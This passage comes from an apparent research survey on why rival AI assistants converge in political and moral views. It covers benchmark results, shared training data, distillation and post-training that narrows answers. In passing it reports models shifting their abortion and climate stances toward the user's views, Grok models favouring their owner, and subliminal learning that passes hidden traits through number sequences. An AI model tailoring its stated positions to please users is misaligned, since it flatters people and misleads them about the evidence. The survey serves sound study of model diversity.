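| Mistral Large | 0.79 | 0.26 | 22 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.77 | 0.43 | 77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 9 |

GPT had the largest gap because it usually wrote balanced texts where the others argued for a position. Grok had the lowest correlation because it favoured different propositions. Compared with the other models, it was more supportive of banning the burqa in public, deporting people for minor offences and requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants.

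All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, but no difference between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers say that in a similar test of US politics, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The Swedish comparison had little power to detect a preference because the voter guides code every party at −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposition, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party on average. The observed distances all fell in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92.

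The models also changed sides on request. When users asked for a case against a proposition, 97 to 99 per cent of the texts argued against it, and when they asked for a case in favour, 83 to 93 per cent argued for it. Because any of the six models can argue the side a user asks for, their default positions matter more to people who don't already know which side they want to hear. The texts were labelled automatically, and Bruinsma's team has not finished checking those labels against human ones.

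In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested models with role-play instead of writing tasks. Eight models acted out 20 scenarios, on subjects such as forming a union or a city's policy towards migrants, under growing pressure to take a position. Three judge models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, scored the values each response expressed. The overall scale runs from −100 (entirely conservative) to 100 (entirely liberal). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, and Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero.

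However, a deliberately balanced response that Khetan and Khetan gave the judges scored 15.5 on average, so zero is not the natural midpoint of this scale. Measured from 15.5, the seven models are only 9 to 23 points to the left, and Grok is about 23 points to the right. Grok also varied most between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 31 points against 8 for GPT, so few of its responses score near its average.

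These results don't fit easily with Barmettler's explanation, which predicts that models will move to the right whenever a question presents concrete trade-offs. Models in the role-plays had to choose between loyalties and say what they had sacrificed, yet their scores barely moved between the first stage and the fourth (0.6 points to the left on average). This may be because the judges scored values rather than decisions. A model that rejected a healthcare bill as badly designed but talked throughout about equality would count as centrist in Barmettler's test and as liberal in this one.

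### Rankings and dilemmas

Researchers test models' moral priorities in two main ways. Models tend to look alike when asked to rank many things, but different when given dilemmas in which two values conflict.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, built by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), uses the ranking method. Models choose between two people, companies or countries at a time, for example by saying which person they trust more to do the right thing. The researchers ask each question in both orders, because models may favour whichever option comes first, and drop any refusals. They then fit a score to each person, company or country, as chess federations do for players. The chance that a model picks A over B depends on how far A's score exceeds B's:

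P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The dashboard reports that AIs clearly favour some people, companies and countries over others, but rival models could still rank them in almost the same order. The method comes from 2025 research that, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #48*, found that some models valued human lives more highly in certain countries than in others.

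A simpler demonstration by the non-profit CivAI gives some evidence that models choose alike. CivAI asked 20 models to name their favourite person from a list of four technology executives and Mahatma Gandhi. When a reporter ran ten trials for The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions*, nearly every model chose Gandhi, but two newer Grok models always chose Elon Musk, who leads the company that made them. The choice is easy, so the result is weak evidence of how models would handle hard cases.

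In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) took 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests, each of which set two values against each other. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests, and judge models scored each response from 6 (strongly favoured a value) to 0 (strongly opposed it). In one request, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural communities less than rich cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairer prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

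At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 of the requests. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed. Claude models gave more weight to ethical responsibility, OpenAI models to efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok to emotional depth. On other values, including social equity, there was no clear pattern by company.

Models can largely agree on rankings and still disagree often on dilemmas. Suppose two models give every option the same score but choose with some randomness. If two options are 400 points apart, each model picks the higher one 91 per cent of the time, and the models disagree about 17 per cent of the time. If the options are 20 points apart, each model picks the higher one only 53 per cent of the time, and they disagree about half the time. Zhang's team deliberately built requests in which both values had a strong claim, so they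 sampled mostly close choices like these. The rate of disagreement they found is therefore not the rate that ordinary users would encounter.

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), a study of conflicts between broad values, fits this account. It describes dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague who exaggerates the results of an experimental drug, when the truth might deprive sick children of their treatment. Models generally ranked privacy and justice above creativity and adaptability, but disagreed substantially about care and freedom.

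Some of these disagreements may not reflect considered positions. Zhang and colleagues found that even models from the same company responded very differently, and that many of the positions looked arbitrary. Models often disagreed where a developer's written rules were unclear or contradictory. Someone using two assistants would still get two answers, but the second might only reflect a different guess about an ambiguous rule. The study is also slanted, because its list of values came from Claude's conversations and its judges were mostly Claude models.

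### Declining to take a side

Models can also appear to agree because they avoid the question. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, measured separately whether a system took a position, what position it took, and whether either depended on the user. The study ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. In most conversations, the scripted user revealed an opinion over several turns of small talk, then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for an answer. An answer that set out both sides without endorsing a view counted as declining to take a position.

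The table gives the results for abortion, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

| System | Answers that took no position (%) | Lowest and highest average stance across user groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76 | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78 | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85 | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | Near the middle |
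| Gemma 4 (Google) | 100 | None |

Surveys usually place an answer that takes no side at the midpoint, which here is 5. A system that declines 85 times in 100 and otherwise averages 1, close to a total ban, averages 4.4 overall and looks moderate. A system that answers 8 to liberal users and 2 to conservative users averages 5, as does one that refuses everybody. Several of the six systems averaged within a few tenths of the midpoint for quite different reasons. Claude, for instance, took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 per cent of those to everyone else.

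All four systems with a range in the table moved towards the user's side when they took a position, though for those that seldom took one, the evidence is only a few answers. Timoneda tested the pattern by assuming that every missing answer would have weakened it as much as possible. Under that assumption, only GPT still showed a tendency to follow the user on abortion. The systems could also show a leaning before anyone asked for their position. DeepSeek declined three quarters of the direct questions about abortion, but its earlier replies had already shifted towards what the user was saying.

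The pattern changed on questions that evidence or common morality has settled. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral told nearly every user that climate change is serious and caused by humans, and all six systems condemned Nazism to every user, including those who expressed sympathy for it. Gemma avoided taking a position with climate sceptics about half the time. On a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus, Grok's answers averaged 6.8 for strong sceptics and 9.6 for a user who had revealed nothing. Every system adapted to the user on pineapple pizza, so the systems can evidently follow a user's opinion, and their restraint on politics must come from training or from rules their developers added.

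GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers, even though both were also among the systems tested. Their scores agreed closely with each other and correlated reasonably well (0.74) with a human coder's on a sample of 700. The main results held using either model's scores alone. But the study covers only five topics at one point in time.

Counting a balanced answer as no answer makes sense when measuring a system's own stance, but it understates how much the answer contributes to viewpoint pluralism. Gemma took no side on abortion, but its first replies set out both sides, so its users saw two positions, whereas a strongly liberal user of GPT mostly saw her own. If all assistants responded as Gemma did, they would be indistinguishable. But if most people use only one assistant, they might still see more competing arguments than if they chose among six assistants that each took a firm line.

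Balance in this sense is only part of a pluralist outlook. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) surveyed four older chatbots and 335 people on value conflicts. The chatbots were better than the people at seeing merit in several sides. They were about equally willing to let differences persist overall, but less willing on some charged issues such as capital punishment. The four chatbots also differed considerably from one another, with Gemini 1.5 Pro the most pluralist and GPT-4o the least.

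### Grok and the rest

Grok is the outlier in most of these comparisons, as expected, since xAI set out to make it differ from its rivals. The effective number, corrected for similarity, roughly measures how much variety Grok adds. If the correlations from the Swedish study are used as the similarities, six equally used models are as diverse as 1.23 wholly distinct ones. Without Grok, the other five are as diverse as 1.14. Grok adds more than any of the others would, but the total stays low even though this calculation gives Grok a sixth of all use. The calculation also leaves out differences in strength, which are most of what sets GPT apart.

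Studies disagree about what makes Grok different. In Sweden, it leaned right on migration, crime and gender. On the Swiss referendums, an earlier version rejected both progressive and conservative proposals. In the dilemmas of Zhang and colleagues, Grok 4 produced the most outliers, responses that differed sharply from those of at least nine of the other eleven models. This was partly because it complied with requests that other models considered harmful, such as requests for dark comedy about suicide. A user who chose Grok for a conservative second opinion would get one on some questions, but on others would get a general reluctance to change anything or a greater willingness to comply with requests.

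Grok's political positions also depend on the version. Timoneda ran the abortion conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and repeated them with Grok 4.3 in July. When Grok 3 took a position, it sided with both liberal and conservative users, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still sided with conservatives but no longer with strong liberals, who got answers between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals counted as 5, the two versions averaged 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary bias score would have shown almost no change. Nobody can repeat the February test because Grok 3 is no longer available.

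## How do shared training data make models alike?

Companies that compete for the same customers train their models on much the same text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) sorts pretraining collections into web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and others. Web pages contain far more prose than the other sources. A Wikipedia release measured in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) holds about 4.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while RefinedWeb, a set of filtered web pages, holds about 600 billion.

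Many developers don't need to crawl the web themselves, because Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007, gives away its copies. It publishes a new crawl of more than two billion pages about once a month. Common Crawl says that more than 80 per cent of GPT-3's training tokens came from filtered versions of its archive. It also cites a Mozilla Foundation study, which found that at least 64 per cent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used such versions. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still calls the archive central to most AI training.

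### How much do the collections overlap?

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that half of the distinct documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, came from C4, which Google filtered from a single Common Crawl snapshot. Such counts can miss shared pages. The English part of Google's multilingual set drew on all of C4's crawl data and more, and is only ten times as large, yet C4's documents made up just 0.04 per cent of it. The researchers suspect that the same pages were formatted differently in the two sets.

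*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists the data sources of seven open models. Four of the seven used some version of the DCLM dataset and four used some version of FineWeb, both of which come from Common Crawl.

Nobody outside the companies can list the training data of closed models. The Mozilla Foundation complained that outsiders did not know whether Microsoft, Google or Meta trained their AI products on Common Crawl, let alone how they filtered it. OpenAI and some of its rivals have bought licences to news archives. Different licences could make models differ, but the companies do not publish how much of their training text comes from these archives.

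Models trained on the same archive miss the same material. Common Crawl gives priority to pages on sites that many others link to, so it is less likely to include communities with little presence online, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*. The New York Times and Facebook block its crawler from most or all of their pages. *Dated Data* (2024) notes that open pretraining sets include the Times's articles only through Common Crawl, never as a direct copy. When the newspaper blocks the crawler, its new articles are missing from all these sets.

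English is heavily over-represented in training data, though estimates of its share of the web vary with the method. W3Techs (2026) found it on 49.7 per cent of websites whose language it could identify, while OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) put it at about 20 per cent of web pages. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cites a figure of 93 per cent for GPT-3's training data. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the share for newer models by having each one generate random text and identifying the languages. By this method, their training data contained a far larger share of English than Common Crawl does.

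The filtered sets still differ, however. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small model to tell which of three sets (C4, RefinedWeb or FineWeb) a passage came from. It was right 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Text generated by models trained on the sets carried the same identifying traces. Some of these traces have little to do with viewpoint, since removing line breaks, lists and similar formatting cut the accuracy of a two-way test from 87 to 72 per cent.

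### Why a better fit brings models together

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its training text. Suppose a share p of the texts that open with a given sentence go on to favour rent caps, and a model gives that continuation the probability q. The model's average loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, has two parts:

loss = H(p) + D(p, q)

H(p) depends only on the text, and no model can avoid it. D(p, q) is the penalty for getting the proportions wrong:

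D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero only when q equals p, so training pushes every model towards the same number. If two models have penalties D₁ and D₂, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart their probabilities can be:

|q₁ − q₂| ≤ √(D₁/2) + √(D₂/2)

For example, suppose p is 0.7 and the two models give 0.6 and 0.8. Their penalties are about 0.022 and 0.028, so the limit on the gap between the models is about 0.22, slightly above the actual gap of 0.2. If further training cuts both penalties to a quarter, the limit falls to about 0.11.

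When the models learn from text collections with different proportions, p₁ and p₂, the limit grows by |p₁ − p₂|. Better training shrinks the penalties but not this difference, so very good models should end up about as far apart as their training texts.

The argument has two weaknesses. Training reduces the average loss over all text, and rent caps are a tiny part of that text, so two models with the same average loss could still differ on rent caps. The argument also implies that models will share the same proportions of views rather than a single answer, because a model that has learned a seventy-thirty split will write the minority view three times in ten. In Parikh's one-word test, answers were much more concentrated than ordinary word frequencies would produce, which suggests that post-training narrows them further.

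### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a much stronger form of this idea. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that as models become more capable, they converge on the same statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or training data, or if one learns from pictures and another from text. A representation is the list of numbers a model converts an input into while processing it. The name refers to Plato's theory that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

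Each model represents inputs in its own coordinates, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead of the coordinates. One method finds a sentence's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. With 1,000 sentences, two unrelated models would share about 1 per cent of these neighbours by chance. Other methods compare the whole pattern of similarities between inputs at once.

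Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. To correct for this, they shuffled the data to measure how similar unrelated representations would look, then calibrated the scores against that baseline. This removed most of the convergence on global measures of similarity. The models still agreed on which items were near neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

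Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the global convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score. Larger models have more chances of a high score, because two 40-layer models give 1,600 comparisons while two 10-layer models give 100. Shi's team showed that calibrating this maximum can by itself make the trend disappear, and they consider global convergence an open question.

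Researchers also disagree about what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on its target. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. It offers a more modest reading, that models may share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. If much of their training data comes from the same websites, that structure includes the habits of the people who write there.

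Similar representations can also lead to different opinions. Two models could both represent rent caps as closely related to housing supply and tenants' rights, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether to support the caps.

### Political text in, political answers out

Ceron and colleagues tested how training text relates to opinions in OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models with no named training set in common. They sampled between about 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each of four pretraining sets and used two language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, only about 5 per cent of the documents were politically engaged, but there were between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

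They then measured each set's position on eight policies as (support − oppose) / (support + oppose). In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 sampled documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives (839 − 217) / 1,056, or 0.59. The table shows the scores calculated from their counts for RefinedWeb, which Falcon 2 was trained on, and the Pile, which Pythia was trained on.

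| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (minority rights, gender equality) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Spending cuts | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Free markets and deregulation | −0.49 | −0.47 |

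Across all four pretraining sets, the average correlation between these profiles was 0.96. Ceron's team conclude that filtering changes the strength of some positions but rarely their direction. They chose the three models to rule out shared data as the explanation, but at least two of the sets draw on the same web archive. RefinedWeb covers Common Crawl's archive from 2008 to 2023, and the Pile includes portions of it from 2013 to 2020.

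The researchers also asked each model about each of 239 policy statements from European voting guides 2,160 times. The models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their training data, and even OLMo's base model showed the pattern. For Pythia, which often gave invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues stress that these correlations do not prove causation. Because the training sets are similar, a model that matches its own will also match the others nearly as well. The result is therefore better evidence of a common source than of a link between one developer's choices and its model's opinions.

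Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoided questionnaires. They measured how well models predict what parties write, using perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) log₂ P(t))

Here P(t) is the probability that the model assigns to text t, and L is the text's length in tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely next tokens. The study covered five base models from Google, Alibaba and Meta and their tuned versions, and used manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages.

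Lerner and Yvon ranked five party families by how easily models predicted their manifestos in ten languages, from 0 (hardest) to 4 (easiest). Equal treatment would give each family an average of 2. Social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3, depending on the model, and nationalist and radical-right parties 0.4 to 0.8. But predictability did not fall steadily from left to right. In European Parliament speeches, the large centre-left and centre-right groups were both easy to predict, while the Greens and liberals were harder. Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a right-wing Eurosceptic group, was nearly as easy to predict as the two large groups.

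Perplexity reflects how familiar a text's wording is to a model, not whether the model agrees with it. Texts from large mainstream parties may have low perplexity because they use the official style common in public documents. Familiarity still matters, because models also tended to translate a party's speeches worse when the speeches had higher perplexity.

Lerner and Yvon conclude that this unequal treatment comes from pretraining, because each base model's perplexities across parties correlated almost perfectly with those of its tuned version (0.97 to 0.99). That conclusion holds for how well models predict texts, but tuning could still change the opinions they express. A developer could reverse a model's answer on rent caps while barely changing how well it predicts a speech about them.

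### Learning from another model's answers

Models can also become alike by learning from one another. Developers train models on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote, because it is cheaper than paying people to write. In distillation, they train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so the student learns how often the teacher expresses each view rather than how often each view appears in human text.

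Suppose 70 per cent of human writing on rent caps takes one side, but a popular assistant takes that side 95 per cent of the time. If the assistant's answers make up a fifth of a new model's training data on the subject, the new model learns a split of 75 to 25 (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 95). If it trains only on the assistant's answers, it learns a split of 95 to 5. Two rival models distilled from the same teacher model will both learn its split and its mistakes.

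Developers in the United States and China dispute how often models are trained on rivals' outputs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, which OpenAI's terms forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of similar conduct. The accusers have a commercial interest and have not released all their evidence. DeepSeek has denied deliberately using OpenAI's outputs in pretraining, but acknowledged that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer can therefore train on a rival's answers unintentionally.

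Mansour and Heckel offer a small piece of independent evidence. They could usually identify which of several leading models had written a response, but they had unusual difficulty telling GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 apart on prompts from OpenHermes, a public collection. They take this as a hint that DeepSeek's fine-tuning data included GPT-4o's responses to those prompts. Both models might instead have learned from a third source.

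Distillation can even transmit traits that the training text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the researchers told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

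The effect is an unlikely cause of similarity between rivals, because Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student came from different base models. It appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in small open models from Alibaba and Google. The later paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs little computation because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. That paper tested only open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The risk is greatest for the many products that developers build on the same free base model and tune on one another's outputs.

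### Separating evidence from repetition

Agreement among models is harmless when independent evidence supports the same conclusion, but it is a problem when models agree because their training text repeats one claim more often than others. The best-supported claim is usually also the most repeated, so a test to distinguish these causes has to use cases where the two claims differ.

With an open training set, researchers could look for questions on which a few reliable documents give the right answer and many pages repeat a wrong one. For example, the set might contain a careful trial showing that a drug's accepted dose is too high, along with hundreds of pages that copy the dose from old textbooks. Researchers would then compare the models' answers with their answers to equally difficult questions where the common answer is right. If models agree because they follow the evidence, their shared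 answers should be right about equally often in both groups. If they agree because they follow the most repeated answer, their shared answers will be wrong in the first group and right in the second.

An experiment could test the cause directly. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the original text and another on the same text plus many paraphrases of one side's claims, which add no new evidence. The response to repetition is:

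r = change in the model's answer / change in that side's share of the text

If the paraphrases raise one side's share from 70 to 80 per cent, r is 1 if the model's support for that side rises by the same amount and 0 if its support does not change. A base model's r should be close to 1, since training rewards it for matching proportions. The finished assistant's r is the one that matters, because post-training might teach it to weigh sources instead of counting them. Ceron and colleagues leave experiments that modify the training data to future work.

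The first test doesn't work for questions of value, such as how much a sitting tenant's security is worth, because no document settles them. The second test still works for these questions, and a high r would mean that the assistants' shared position came from how often people had written it down.

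## How do post-training and evaluation make models alike?

Post-training gives a base model a consistent way of answering. Rival assistants become alike if their developers narrow the range of answers towards the same ones.

### Examples, then rankings

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each next word in a set of good sample answers, just as pretraining does for ordinary text, so a well-trained model should reproduce the mix of views in those answers. If a third of the sample answers on high rents recommend caps, about a third of the model's answers should too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model and can make its answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the examples.

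Preference optimisation adjusts the model towards answers that earn a high score from a reward model, which has learned from people's rankings. A model trained only for reward may drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the one that fine-tuning produced. The training then maximises:

average reward − b × D(new, start)

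D is the measure of mismatch used earlier for pretraining, and b sets the size of the penalty for drifting. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), fits the rankings without a separate reward model but has the same optimum.

### What the reward does to a spread of answers

At the optimum, the developer can gain nothing by moving a little probability from one answer to another. This is the case when R(y) − b × ln(new(y)/start(y)) is equal for every answer y, where R(y) is the answer's reward. Rearranging gives the result derived in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

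new(y) = start(y) × exp(R(y)/b) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model recommends three policies for high rents in different proportions, the raters slightly prefer the first, and b is 0.1.

| Answer | Starting share (%) | Reward | exp(reward/b) | New share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build more homes | 50 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 92 |
| Cap rents | 30 | 0.8 | 2,981 | 7.5 |
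| Subsidise tenants | 20 | 0.6 | 403 | 0.7 |

A reward 0.2 higher multiplies an answer's odds against another by about seven. With b at 1, the same rewards would give shares of 57, 28 and 15 per cent, close to the starting ones.

Now suppose that, before reward training, a rival's model recommends caps 50 per cent of the time and building 30 per cent. If the rival's raters give the same rewards, its model ends up recommending building 81 per cent of the time, and the two models' rate of agreement rises from 34 to 76 per cent. But if the rival's raters prefer caps by the same margin, its model recommends caps 92 per cent of the time, and the two models agree only 14 per cent of the time. Reward training makes each model more uniform in every case, but it makes rivals alike only if they train on similar rewards.

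### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it has to combine the judgements of raters who disagree. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show how training on that score can amplify the majority's preference. In the usual method, the gap in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 80 per cent of raters prefer the first, the odds are 4 to 1. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often, and b, the weight on the penalty for departing from that model, is 0.1. The formula for the trained model then raises those odds to the tenth power, about a million to one, so the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. Under the same assumptions, a split of 55 to 45 becomes 88 to 12.

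The reward model can't distinguish a population in which a fifth of people firmly support the minority answer from one in which everybody is a little unsure. Following the majority is sensible if the disagreement is noise, such as the occasional careless rater on a spelling question, but the minority on rent control may be tenants with different priorities. Slocum and colleagues used preference data in which raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and they note that much of this disagreement may have been random.

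Slocum's team say that b is usually between 0.01 and 0.1. They attribute the loss of variety to the drift penalty, because a single setting controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how widely it spreads its answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only restrains. The formula is consistent with both explanations. Without a penalty, the model would always give the top-scoring answer, and a penalty of the usual size restrains this tendency very little.

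### Which stage narrows the answers?

Early research pointed to preference optimisation as a source of similarity. Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback made a model's summaries less varied, both for the same text and across texts. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on errors. The researchers had copies of one model answer two-option questions about common misconceptions, and compared the checkpoints (saved versions) that developers had released from before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the smaller version of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation between the copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80. In a version nearly nine times as large, it rose from 0.47 to 0.75.

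This shows that one model became more consistent in its mistakes. Begin's team did not compare models from different families before and after DPO, so the result does not show that DPO made competing models' mistakes alike. Among finished models from four families, the error correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.68 between copies of the same model.

Mingyi Liu's *The Alignment Tax* (2026) also names DPO as the main cause, on weaker evidence. Liu asked three successive checkpoints of one model 200 questions, ten times each, and grouped similar answers. All ten answers fell into a single group on none of the questions for the base model, 1.5 per cent after fine-tuning and 4 per cent after DPO. But the average number of groups per question fell by about the same amount at each step, from 9.28 to 8.63 and then to 8.01.

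Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the answer depends on the training data. They compared versions of OLMo 3, another open model from the Allen Institute, on 15 tasks, and measured how much 16 answers to the same request differed. The Think version, which learned to reason step by step from the outputs of two other models, lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and almost nothing afterwards. The Instruct version, which learned from a broader mix of data, had lost 38 per cent after fine-tuning and lost another 23 points in DPO. The two finished with about the same diversity, 38 and 34 per cent of the base model's. Versions that skipped both stages and trained only with rewards that a computer can check kept 93 per cent. (The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the Instruct version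 started its fine-tuning from the Think version.)

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone, only 38 per cent of the narrowing remained on a set of programming problems, and 83 per cent remained on a test of following precise instructions. A model judge also preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. But the Think version lost 78 per cent of its diversity on prompts about contested values, where there were no wrong answers to remove.

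These studies all measure how varied one model's answers are. Whether competition yields pluralism depends more on whether a model's answers move towards its rivals', which Parikh's one-word test can measure. He ran the test on open checkpoints and scored each one against the 105 models in his main study. A lower score means the checkpoint's answers are closer to those models' answers.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
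|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In all three models, supervised fine-tuning was the training stage that moved answers most towards the common ones. It raised the share of OLMo 3.1's answers that matched the most common one from 23 to 54 per cent. Part of this change is learning to answer the question, since a base model may not name a tree at all. To allow for this, Parikh also looked at the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent by chance. Fine-tuning did not make OLMo 3.1 rank that answer first more often, but it concentrated probability on the model's first choice.

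DPO may have mattered little here because raters have no reason to prefer an oak to a beech. If two answers get the same reward, the formula leaves their odds unchanged. People do have preferences about rent control, so preference optimisation could have a much larger effect on political answers than on tree names, but Parikh's test can't show whether it does.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also trace the common answers back to base models. When they prompted three base models with "Sure! Happy to help" and the start of a metaphor, all three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Meta's Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, while OLMo and Alibaba's Qwen mostly compared it to a thief. They then fine-tuned Llama on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt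 the sandwich comparison and kept writing about rivers, but adding a single river example increased the river's lead.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a shared habit but not introduce one. In their own results, however, an implausible metaphor took hold after the team had repeated it five to seven times. Parikh's results include another exception. When asked 200 times to pick a word, OLMo 3.1's base model never chose *serendipity*, but after fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14 per cent. The fine-tuning data included a simulated random-word tool that returned *serendipity* more often than any other word. Parikh notes that this is a correlation, but it suggests how a habit can pass from one model to others through examples that models write.

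### Shared teachers, judges and rankings

OLMo 3's developers publish their training data, which shows how much rival models can share. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Think version learned from Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1, and the Instruct version's examples came partly from three of OpenAI's GPT models. A GPT model also judged some of the preference pairs. Training rewards the answers a judge prefers, so two developers who use the same judge train towards the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* found that model judges and reward models prefer the most common kind of answer, as Parikh notes. Companies with closed models don't publish such details, so outsiders don't know how often they use the same judges.

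Human raters can also make models alike. Specialist firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI have supplied ratings to several leading developers, so some of the same people may have judged rival models using similar instructions. The companies also borrow one another's standards. When OpenAI described its method of training on human rankings in 2022, it took its definition of a well-behaved model, "helpful, honest, and harmless", from researchers at Anthropic. These links are suggestive, but no one can measure how much similarity they cause without the guidelines and the ratings.

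Public leaderboards, the best known of which is LMArena, the voting site described earlier, give developers a common target. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and that training on the site's data could greatly improve a model's results on similar questions. LMArena disputed parts of their analysis. If several companies select and train models this way, they optimise for the same voters. But those voters mostly reward clarity, length and a pleasant manner, so a leaderboard may standardise style more than opinion.

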